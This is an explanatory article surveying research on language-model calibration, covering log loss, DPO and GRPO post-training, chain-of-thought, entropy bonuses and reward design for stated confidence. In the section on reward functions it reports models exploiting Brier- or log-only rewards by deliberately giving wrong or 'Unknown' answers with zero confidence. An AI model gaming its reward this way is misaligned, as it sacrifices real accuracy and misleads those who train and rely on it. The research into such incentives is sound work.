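Most answers, unlike a single letter, take more than one token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) extended the comparison to open-ended questions by measuring what they call semantic calibration. They drew 50 responses to each question at T = 1 and grouped them by meaning. For maths, a program usually did this by extracting and comparing the final answers, while a second language model grouped the responses to other questions.

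The model's semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and its accuracy depends only on whether that group's answer is right. Semantic calibration is how closely this confidence matches accuracy.

Base training scores individual tokens and does not directly measure the calibration of meanings, so a model could in principle predict wording well while misjudging how often its answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore set out to explain why this calibration appears at all.

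### How log loss could produce semantic calibration

Their argument starts from a model that is miscalibrated. Suppose that on questions where the largest group has 70% of the probability, its answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment would lower the loss: on every such question, scale down all the responses in the largest group until they total 60%, and scale up the rest to 40%. The right answer's probability is then multiplied by 0.6/0.7 in 60% of cases and by 0.4/0.3 in the other 40%. The average change in loss is

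−0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ −0.023 nats

So the model could have lowered its loss without learning any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this type would lower its loss.

The next step is to assume that base training runs long enough, on enough text, to find any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models trained in the usual way.

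An adjustment is easy to learn if the model can estimate how likely its response is to end up giving each answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't rescale whole answers directly. To lower the probability of answering "Canberra" by 10 percentage points, it has to change the probabilities of openings such as "The", "It's" and "Canberra", according to how likely each is to lead to that answer. It therefore needs to estimate, before the first token, how often its response will end up meaning "Canberra", but it doesn't need to know whether Canberra is correct. The team proves that if such estimates are available at every point in the response, a small added circuit can carry out the adjustment.

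This condition can be tested without an answer key. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, the researchers trained a low-rank adapter, a small add-on, to predict the model's own distribution of final answers directly from the question. They tested three response styles on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, for a total of 15 cases. Where the adapter learned the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. The adapter learned poorly and the original model was poorly calibrated when responses included written-out reasoning, and also when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

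Log loss alone does not ensure calibration, since image classifiers also train on it and are sometimes badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when developers stop training. Classifier developers often keep training after the loss on new data has begun to rise, as long as accuracy improves, whereas language model developers usually stop earlier. The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. If most of that text repeats a misconception, a model can match it closely and still be confidently wrong.

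### Direct answers before and after post-training

The main experiments consisted of over 650 evaluations of base and instruct (post-trained) models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K; OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of mostly competition-level maths problems; TriviaQA, a trivia collection; and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that are deliberately hard for language models.

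Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, even for models with under a billion parameters, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' results for multiple-choice letters. A small model can be calibrated even if it answers few questions correctly, provided its sampled answers vary on the questions it can't answer.

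Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. To narrow down the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with a version trained with SFT and a version trained with SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training, rather than instruction-following in general, caused the miscalibration, because SFT also teaches a model to follow instructions, but with log loss.

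DPO also uses a log loss, but applies it to choices between answers. In the example with A and B, suppose people prefer the right answer, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. DPO's loss is lowest when β times the change in A's log-odds equals ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the change is 4.05, which multiplies the odds by about 58 and raises the model's probability of A from 60% to 98.9%. The model would match the preference data perfectly but be overconfident by almost 39 percentage points.

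The Mistral comparison is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, however, because DPO optimises preferences without drawing and rewarding new answers. The theory also doesn't show that reward training must break calibration. It gives a reason to expect calibration after training with log loss and no reason to expect it otherwise, but a reward-trained model could still be calibrated, for instance because it is nearly always right. The abstract's claim that reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration is therefore stronger than the theory supports, and stronger than the paper's statement elsewhere that post-training "can break" it.

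### Chain-of-thought reasoning

Models can also be miscalibrated without any post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on maths problems when they had to answer immediately, but poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought), so the subject itself wasn't the cause.

The base models were underconfident. Suppose 35 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 15 reach wrong answers that differ from one another. The most common answer is right, but its share is only 70%. If this happens on every question, accuracy is 100% and the model is underconfident by 30 percentage points. The 70% is an accurate success rate for a single attempt, but it understates how likely the most common answer is to be right.

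Log loss doesn't correct this. To raise the share to 100%, the model would have to make chains that lead to the eventual majority answer more likely, and on a hard problem it can't predict that answer before doing the reasoning. This is also why reasoning is useful, since it produces answers the model couldn't have given straight away.

Instruct models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, possibly because the majority answer on easier problems is usually right even when some attempts fail, while attempts at harder problems can agree on a wrong answer. In the underconfident cases, lower answer-level entropy could improve calibration. For example, if training raised agreement from 70% to 95% on questions where the majority answer was already right, the gap between agreement and accuracy would shrink from 30 percentage points to 5.

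### Holding the training data fixed

Besides differing in entropy, base and instruct models were trained on different data, and instruct models usually work in a chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the loss of calibration to this format, citing evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

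To control for differences in data, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted labels summed to 1. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The training data included both kinds of task and the yes-or-no questions. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

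| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

This comes close to a direct test of the example with A and B. On similar questions about whether an answer is right, training with log loss produced graded probabilities, while GRPO and DPO left confidence close to 0 or 1. The difference mattered in one application, where the model looked up documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that triggered a search rose from 1.6% to 83.5% for the SFT model, but only from 25.0% to 30.6% for the original model, whose confidence scores were almost all near 0 or 1.

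The experiment doesn't show that GRPO damages a calibrated model. Qwen3's training had already included reinforcement learning, and ECE fell slightly under GRPO, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. In their abstract, they still list GRPO as having degraded the reliability of confidence, although AUROC barely changed. The experiment better supports the finding that a further stage of SFT can restore calibration after reinforcement learning. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the three methods have different objectives. Isolating it would require experiments that vary entropy within one reinforcement-learning recipe.

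### Long scientific answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that tests how far these findings extend to science questions and newer reasoning models. The team first repeated the GPT-4 report's test on models from several developers, using four multiple-choice datasets. After instruction tuning, many models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, which the team calls polarisation. Calibration was worse on reasoning problems than on factual recall.

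Mistral's own instruct models were an exception. Since the miscalibrated DPO model in the earlier comparison also started from a Mistral base, the post-training recipe seems to matter more than the base model. However, the comparison with base models is weakened because their scores depend much more on rescaling. Under the chosen prompt, base models put an average of only 24% of their probability on the four letters, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models.

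Reasoning models varied by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were polarised, while Qwen3 and two DeepSeek-R1 models had spread-out probabilities and were calibrated at least as well as base models. Müller and colleagues suggest that differences in training are responsible but can't test this, because the developers haven't disclosed enough. The DeepSeek models are distilled versions, trained by SFT to imitate R1's responses, so their good calibration fits the log-loss account. Magistral often failed to finish reasoning, so the team cut it off and inserted a sentence asking for a letter, which may have affected its confidence.

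ECE can hide polarisation. A model that answers 95% of an easy test correctly and gives every answer almost 100% confidence has an ECE of only about 0.05.

The second part of the benchmark used 685,000 long responses from 12 instruct and reasoning models, with ten samples per prompt. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science. Agreement among the ten samples tracked accuracy well across models and datasets. The models were also asked to judge whether their own answers were true. The probability they gave to "True" did not track accuracy well, and was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

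Müller and colleagues present this as an extension of semantic calibration from short answers to long reasoning. But Nakkiran and colleagues had already tested chain-of-thought on maths and found poor calibration, so the results partly conflict. Differences in method may explain some of this. On the newer benchmark's multiple-choice questions, models judged each option separately as right or wrong, so errors couldn't scatter over many answers. Its summary measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, and this would be perfect even if every group were overconfident by 20 percentage points. The long-answer test also included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training improved or worsened the agreement signal.

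The studies also disagree about whether polarisation destroys information. Müller and colleagues argue that a polarised model has irrecoverably lost the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. They base this on the shape of the distributions and don't use AUROC, which measures that separation. Xie and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.806 in a model whose confidence was already bunched at the extremes. That model, at least, kept much of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, even though its confidence scores were no longer believable as probabilities.

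## Does lower entropy itself cause overconfidence?

Reinforcement learning lowers entropy, and models trained with it are often overconfident, but the lower entropy need not cause the overconfidence. Three mechanisms could explain it. First, training may concentrate probability on one answer faster than accuracy improves, in which case keeping entropy up should reduce overconfidence. Second, the reward may cause overconfidence because a right answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 99%. The remedy would then be a training signal that depends on confidence. Third, the model's written reasoning may settle the answer before researchers measure the answer's probability, so that the answer token has a high probability with or without reinforcement learning.

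### Varying the entropy bonus

Jin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a dose-response test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO four times, changing only α, the weight on the entropy bonus. A weight of −0.001 rewards the model for lowering its entropy, and 0 is ordinary GRPO. A weight of 0.001 reduced the collapse, and at 0.002, entropy kept rising in the later stages of training. They then separated correct responses from incorrect ones and averaged the token log-probabilities in each response.

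Before training, correct responses generally had higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. After ordinary GRPO, the log-probabilities of both had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. These changes were largest in the run at −0.001, followed by those at 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and entropy collapse was most severe in the same order. Jin and colleagues call this a potential correlation, and their evidence for it comes from one model trained only on mathematics.

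Part of the result follows from definitions. When a model samples a token at T = 1, the expected log-probability of that token is Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is minus the entropy. The average log-probability of the model's own responses is therefore roughly minus policy entropy, so any run with less entropy will look more confident on this measure. The only independent evidence is the gap in log-probability between right and wrong responses.

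Even the gap narrows partly because log-probabilities can't go above zero. Before training, this model's log-probabilities averaged about −0.37 and about 20% of its responses were right. With those figures, the gap can be at most 0.46, which happens if right responses average 0 and wrong ones −0.46. After GRPO with one update per batch, the average was about −0.12 and about 44% of responses were right, so the gap can be at most 0.21. A narrower gap also doesn't necessarily make right and wrong responses harder to tell apart. If every log-probability shrank to a third of its size, so would the gap, but the ranking of responses, and therefore AUROC, would stay the same. This test didn't include AUROC or ECE.

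### Whether the ranking gets worse

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured the ranking directly in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, using the same base model and a version with 1.5 billion parameters. They computed AUROC separately for each question, with average log-probability as the confidence, and averaged the results. During GRPO training without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, the average AUROC fell as accuracy rose. The trained 7B model scored 0.54 on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, which is barely above chance. The model had therefore lost information about which of its responses were right, which a uniform rise in confidence would not explain. In a related result, *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that a base model's confidence in its wrong answers varied widely, but after GRPO it was high for right and wrong answers alike.

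Wang and colleagues blame the reward. They show that, to a first approximation, GRPO's average update increases

E[(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)·(R₁ − R₂)]

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the average log-probabilities of two responses to the same question, and R₁ and R₂ are their rewards. This favours a higher log-probability for the right response, but it counts the size of each gap rather than the number of pairs in the right order. Suppose right responses lead wrong ones by 0.30 in one pair and 0.05 in another. If the leads change to 0.50 and −0.05, their sum rises from 0.35 to 0.45, yet the share of pairs in the right order falls from 100% to 50%.

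The proof shows that GRPO doesn't guarantee a good ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking must get worse, even though the abstract's word "inevitably" suggests this. A score of 0.54 also means that right responses still had lower perplexity than wrong ones slightly more often than the reverse, although the abstract describes the opposite.

Their alternative, CAPO, gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order. With the 7B model's setting, a pair in which the wrong response leads by 0.4 gets about 2.2 times the weight of a pair in which the right response leads by the same amount. CAPO also filters out right responses that the base model finds very improbable, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that it finds very probable, which may be nearly correct. On AIME 2025, the ranking score rose to 0.79 for the 7B model, with accuracy comparable to GRPO's. Adding only the filter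 to GRPO did not improve the score.

CAPO improved the ranking without an entropy bonus, which supports the idea that the reward is the problem. But entropy stayed stable under CAPO, whereas it normally falls under GRPO, so the higher entropy could have helped.

### Calibration error from a base model

In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy and measured expected calibration error (ECE). They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on competition mathematics and tested its calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They defined confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. They also included versions that learned only from responses with positive advantages or only from responses with negative advantages.

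| Training | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 0.102 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 35.0 | 0.210 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.0 | 0.125 |
| Positive advantages only, no KL penalty | 37.9 | 0.190 |
| Negative advantages only, no KL penalty | 31.0 | 0.242 |

Without the KL penalty, entropy fell almost to zero and ECE doubled. With it, entropy levelled off much higher and ECE rose only slightly. Li and colleagues conclude that the collapse directly explains the high ECE. However, GRPO without the penalty lowered accuracy on these questions by 13.9 percentage points and raised ECE by 10.8. If the model was already overconfident and its confidence stayed the same, the loss of accuracy alone could account for the whole increase in ECE. The KL penalty preserved both accuracy and entropy, so the comparison can't separate their effects on ECE.

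Training only on negative advantages gave the worst ECE. Li and colleagues report that this model became less certain, giving even correct answers with low confidence. So high entropy can also come with poor calibration.

Their own method, CARE, limits the KL penalty on tokens whose probability has risen but still strongly discourages large drops in probability. On the 3B model, its entropy and ECE (0.132) were both between those of the other two GRPO runs. On a 7B model, its ECE was 0.086, slightly better than the 0.095 with the ordinary KL penalty and close to the base model's 0.089. Training the 7B model without a penalty again greatly reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, so the same problem of interpretation applies.

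### When reasoning settles the answer

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final token may be a poor measure of its uncertainty. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that end in a single decision token, such as an option letter or "Safe", and used that token's probability as the model's confidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, or OpenAI's content-moderation data. They also tested each model on a related dataset it had not trained on, making four datasets in all.

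The results for the 8B model on CommonsenseQA are typical. ECE is in percentage points, and the last row is the team's own method.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.51 | 16.78 |
| SFT | 81.33 | 5.96 |
| GRPO | 83.78 | 14.80 |
| GRPO with a calibration loss | 82.36 | 10.55 |

GRPO seems to have improved calibration slightly, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the fall in ECE to higher accuracy. Adding accuracy and ECE supports this, because the sum equals average confidence if a model is overconfident in every group of answers. The sum rose from 97.3% before GRPO to 98.6% after, so confidence increased, but by less than accuracy. The sum increased in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

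The paper calls the starting models "base", but they had already gone through post-training. According to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 training ends with GRPO. In their appendix, Yaldiz and colleagues also acknowledge that a calibrated starting model remains untested, and note that well-calibrated instruction-tuned models are hard to find. They expect GRPO to make such a model overconfident, but their experiment shows only that GRPO failed to correct overconfidence the models already had.

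To see why, the team sampled 64 reasoned answers to each question from the starting models. Depending on the model and dataset, 94.6% to 99.9% of the answers had a decision token with a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model samples, so it had almost no moderately confident answers to reinforce.

The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different answer on another question. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 1. The decision token seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, whatever the model would otherwise have answered.

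Measuring confidence by the probability of the decision token can make a model look overconfident even when its answers have not collapsed. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer in 60% of attempts and to a particular wrong one in the other 40%. If the decision token has a probability near 1 each time, the model appears overconfident by 40 percentage points. Yet its answer-level entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum for two answers, and an estimate based on agreement between samples would correctly put its success rate at 60%.

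The comparison with SFT has a related weakness, because the SFT models learned to give their decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. SFT's lower ECE could therefore come from log loss, the absence of reasoning, or both.

The team's remedy still uses GRPO to train the reasoning, but trains the decision token with a separate log loss. The target is 100% probability for the chosen option if it is right, and equal probability for every option if it is wrong. This lowered ECE by 3 to 8 percentage points relative to ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations, mostly with little change in accuracy.

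However, the targets build in some overconfidence. For a choice between "Safe" and "Unsafe" that is right with probability a, the average target for the chosen option is a + (1 − a)/2. A model that is right 80% of the time should therefore settle at 90% confidence. On OpenAI's moderation data, the 8B model was 88.5% accurate, which would leave it about 6 points overconfident even at the optimum. Its measured ECE was 7.1, compared with 10.7 under ordinary GRPO. Because the added loss acts on only one token per response, it can change the measured confidence while barely affecting average policy entropy.

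### Overconfidence without reasoning

Reasoning can't explain every case of overconfidence. In Xie and colleagues' comparison of SFT, GRPO and DPO, the GRPO and DPO models were extremely confident even when they gave a label straight away. PPO appears only in the theoretical analysis, so the experiments don't test it directly.

Answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, were sorted into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, nine groups had an average confidence that rounded to 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 72% to 99%. The starting model showed much the same pattern. After SFT, average confidence ranged from 0.61 in the lowest group to 0.99 in the highest, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 99%.

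Their results on TriviaQA help separate the effect of lost entropy from the effect of the reward. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when judging its own answer. Each row below shows the two neighbouring groups between which that probability jumped.

| Model | Accuracy and confidence below the jump | Accuracy and confidence above the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 24%, 0.23 | 34%, 0.98 |
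| After GRPO | 44%, 0.01 | 67%, 0.96 |
| After DPO | 42%, 0.29 | 62%, 1.00 |

GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The best policy under that reward is to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so the jump should occur at an accuracy of 50%. If training had only sharpened the original probabilities, the jump would have stayed where "Yes" and "No" were equally likely before training, at an accuracy of roughly 24% to 34%. Instead, it moved towards 50%, as expected under this reward. GRPO also left the model underconfident about some answers. One group had a confidence of 0.00 but was right 30% of the time.

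SFT, which uses log loss, replaced the jump with a gradual rise. On the same task, group confidence rose from 0.12 to 0.94 as accuracy rose from 5% to 98%. The training data included the model's own right and wrong answers, along with the correct verdict on each.

Xie and colleagues recommend this kind of SFT as a repair after reinforcement learning. For maths and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct answers, because unfamiliar solutions could damage its abilities. For example, training on GSM8K's original solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The repair worked on Qwen's released model, but they did not test it on the models they had trained themselves with GRPO and DPO.

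### Separating the three explanations

When a model answers directly, the entropy of its answers limits how well calibrated it can be. Suppose a model picks the answer it considers more likely to each yes-or-no question and is right 80% of the time. If it is calibrated, the average entropy of its answer probabilities must be at least 0.28 nats. It reaches this minimum when it is certain on 60% of the questions and gives each answer a probability of 50% on the rest. If entropy falls to zero while the model still makes mistakes, it must be overconfident. In this narrow sense, the second premise is true by definition.

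But restoring entropy doesn't necessarily restore calibration. Consider again the questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time, and add an entropy bonus of weight α to the reward. The best probability q for A then satisfies

q / (1 − q) = exp(0.2/α)

With α = 0.49, the optimum is 60%, so the model is calibrated on these questions. But on questions where A is right 90% of the time, the optimum with the same bonus is only 84%. The bonus rewards spread, and no single weight makes confidence match accuracy on every type of question, so a right-or-wrong reward plus an entropy bonus is still not a proper scoring rule.

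A fall in entropy does not by itself determine how overconfident a model becomes, because accuracy may rise too. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded instruction-tuned models for low entropy, with no reward for correct answers. Accuracy still improved across several model families and benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH500. Some maths models gained a lot because they had struggled to follow instructions and started with scores near zero.

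The experiments suggest that when models answer directly, overconfidence comes mainly from a reward that ignores confidence. This explains why the jump on TriviaQA moved towards 50% and why log loss produced graded confidence on the same data. On this account, entropy loss is part of how overconfidence arises, because the reward keeps pushing probability towards the better option. Near-certain decision tokens after a chain of thought are better explained by the reasoning having already determined the answer, since they can occur even when the model's answers vary between attempts.

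Jin and colleagues' four runs fit this account, but they would also fit one in which entropy itself matters. A sharper test would compare training under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward with training under a signal that depends on confidence, holding policy entropy at the same level in both. It would then compare ECE and AUROC, measuring confidence by agreement between complete answers, which a near-certain final token can't distort.

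## Confidence stated as a number

A model can give the same reply every time and still express doubt. Suppose one model answers "yes" in 60% of its samples and "no" in the rest, without stating its confidence. Its answer-level entropy is 0.67 nats. Another model always writes "Yes, 60% sure", so its entropy is zero. Both convey the same belief, but a user can learn it from one reply by the second model and would have to ask the first the same question many times.

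If "yes" is right for 60% of such questions, the second model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it answers "yes" 100% of the time. A model with low entropy can therefore still report its uncertainty accurately. The accuracy of the stated confidence depends more on whether training favours writing "60%" or "99%".

### Rewarding an honest number

Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, depends on the number the model writes. If a model states a confidence of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

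p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. At p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for writing 60% and 0.39 for writing 99%. Varying the number between samples also raises the average penalty, because the variance of q adds to it. The best policy always writes "60%", so under this reward the ideal entropy of the stated number is zero.

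The Brier score has a serious flaw when used alone, because a model could avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. A model that honestly reports its confidence p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fix this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty whether the answer is right or wrong. An honest model then expects a reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.36 for the "60% sure" answer and zero for a deliberately wrong one.

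The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but combining it with a reward for correctness can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the log penalty is subtracted in both cases. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly expects 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. It would do better to give a wrong answer with confidence near zero, which earns about 0. The same is true whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

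*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for removing the incentive to make deliberate mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, f(c) the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If stating c = p maximizes the expected reward, then an honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Deliberate mistakes lower p, so they can't increase the expected reward as long as the reward for a right answer is at least as large as the reward for a wrong one at the same confidence.

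Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct show that models do exploit badly designed rewards. With only a Brier or log score, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. Adding 1 to the log score for right answers helped on some datasets but not others. On a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, accuracy on the hardest questions was 2%, compared with 21% under a plain right-or-wrong reward. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Under the RLCR reward, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the plain reward on every dataset.

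Tan and colleagues also designed some rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The models' average bias mostly followed the order the rewards were meant to produce. The plain right-or-wrong reward, which is the limiting case with no penalty for overconfidence, generally produced the most overconfident models.

### What training on correctness alone does

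Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing the paragraphs needed for the answer from some of them. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, once with a right-or-wrong reward (RLVR) and once with RLCR. They then measured stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training, including trivia, maths and graduate-level science.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets (%) | ECE on other datasets |
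|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, with a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3 | 0.34 | 52.6 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7 | 0.09 | 56.5 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose so much. The trained model had an accuracy of 63% and an ECE of 0.37, which it would also have if it claimed about 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

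The rise in ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other datasets would be better evidence of harm, because accuracy barely changed, if the prompts had been the same. The base model's prompt asked it to analyse its confidence, while the RLVR model only had to complete a sentence giving a number after its answer. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on these datasets was 0.39, about the same as the base model's. Much of the apparent damage may therefore come from the prompt, which weakens the abstract's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration.

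In the same experiment, the answer probabilities contained information about correctness that the stated confidence didn't reflect. After RLVR, the probabilities of the answer tokens on HotpotQA were about as overconfident as the stated numbers, with an ECE of 0.36, but they still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72. In the maths experiments, neither signal was much use for this, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.47.

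RLCR greatly improved the calibration of the stated numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09 when the model skipped the written analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. In maths, ECE was 0.39 before training, 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR. The improvement carried over less well to unfamiliar questions, where ECE was 0.21. When the RLCR model gave different answers to the same question in different samples, its confidence in them sometimes added up to more than 100%.

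Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern after applying GRPO to Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, in its non-thinking mode. Across five maths benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 while accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. ECE fell by less than accuracy rose, which suggests that stated confidence increased. It also became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, as AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532.

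Ma and colleagues report that average confidence on AIME 2024 problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO. They don't say which kind of confidence this was, but it was probably based on token probabilities rather than stated confidence. The overconfidence scores they plot alongside it rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which matches their results for token probabilities. The overconfidence score for stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

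Even that identification is uncertain, because with an accuracy of 27.5% and an ECE of 0.461 on these problems, average token-based confidence before training could have been at most 0.74. The overconfidence score is also hard to interpret, because after GRPO it exceeds the total ECE of 0.248, even though by definition it counts only some of the gaps that make up ECE. The rise from 0.88 to 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that GRPO makes models state higher numbers.

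### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts the number

A reward for reporting probabilities honestly can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed this with questions whose answers are partly random, such as whether an experiment will produce a strong effect. The model states a probability, and its reward is the log score, a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome.

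They compared four ways of computing the advantage: standard GRPO, GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and PPO. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group, and PPO subtracts an estimate made by a separate trained network.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested a toy model instead of a language model. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own random rate of positive outcomes, and the model learned to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. When trained with GRPO, it chose 99% if the true rate was above 50% and 1% if it was below.

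In the second test, they trained Qwen3-4B on data from experiments that used CRISPR to reduce the activity of single genes in cells. Given a gene and a pattern of gene activity described by 15 marker genes, the model had to state the probability that reducing that gene's activity would strongly affect the pattern. The effect was strong in half the training examples, and the evaluation used genes that were not in the training data.

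| Algorithm | ECE, toy task | ECE, CRISPR task | AUROC, CRISPR task | Accuracy, CRISPR task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four, so differences in ability can't explain the differences in ECE. But the CRISPR comparison is somewhat unfavourable to GRPO. Its validation reward began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the late checkpoint that was best for the other methods, to see where it would end up. Stopping earlier might have given a lower ECE.

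A calculation shows why the division causes overconfidence. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's predictions for a question are all close to 70%. Raising a prediction by one percentage point adds about 0.01/0.7 = 0.014 to the reward if the outcome is positive and subtracts about 0.01/0.3 = 0.033 if it is negative. Weighted by 70% and 30%, the gain and the loss are both 0.01, so they cancel and the prediction does not change.

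All the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome. The standard deviation of their rewards is about 2.3 times as large after a negative outcome as after a positive one. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so a higher prediction gains as much from a positive outcome as it loses from a negative one. Positive outcomes are more common, so the prediction rises. The push is proportional to 2p − 1, whatever number the predictions cluster around. They therefore move to 99% when p is above one half and to 1% when it is below, as in the toy task.

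In effect, the division turns a proper scoring rule back into a right-or-wrong reward. Bereket and Leskovec reach a similar conclusion with an approximate formula for the average advantage:

p·(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)·(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

Here r₁ is the prediction's reward after a positive outcome, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of all predictions' rewards after that outcome. r₀, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities after a negative outcome. Without σ₁ and σ₀, the expression is the true advantage. They found the same distortion in the advantages when they replaced the log score with the Brier score, but they didn't train models with the Brier score.

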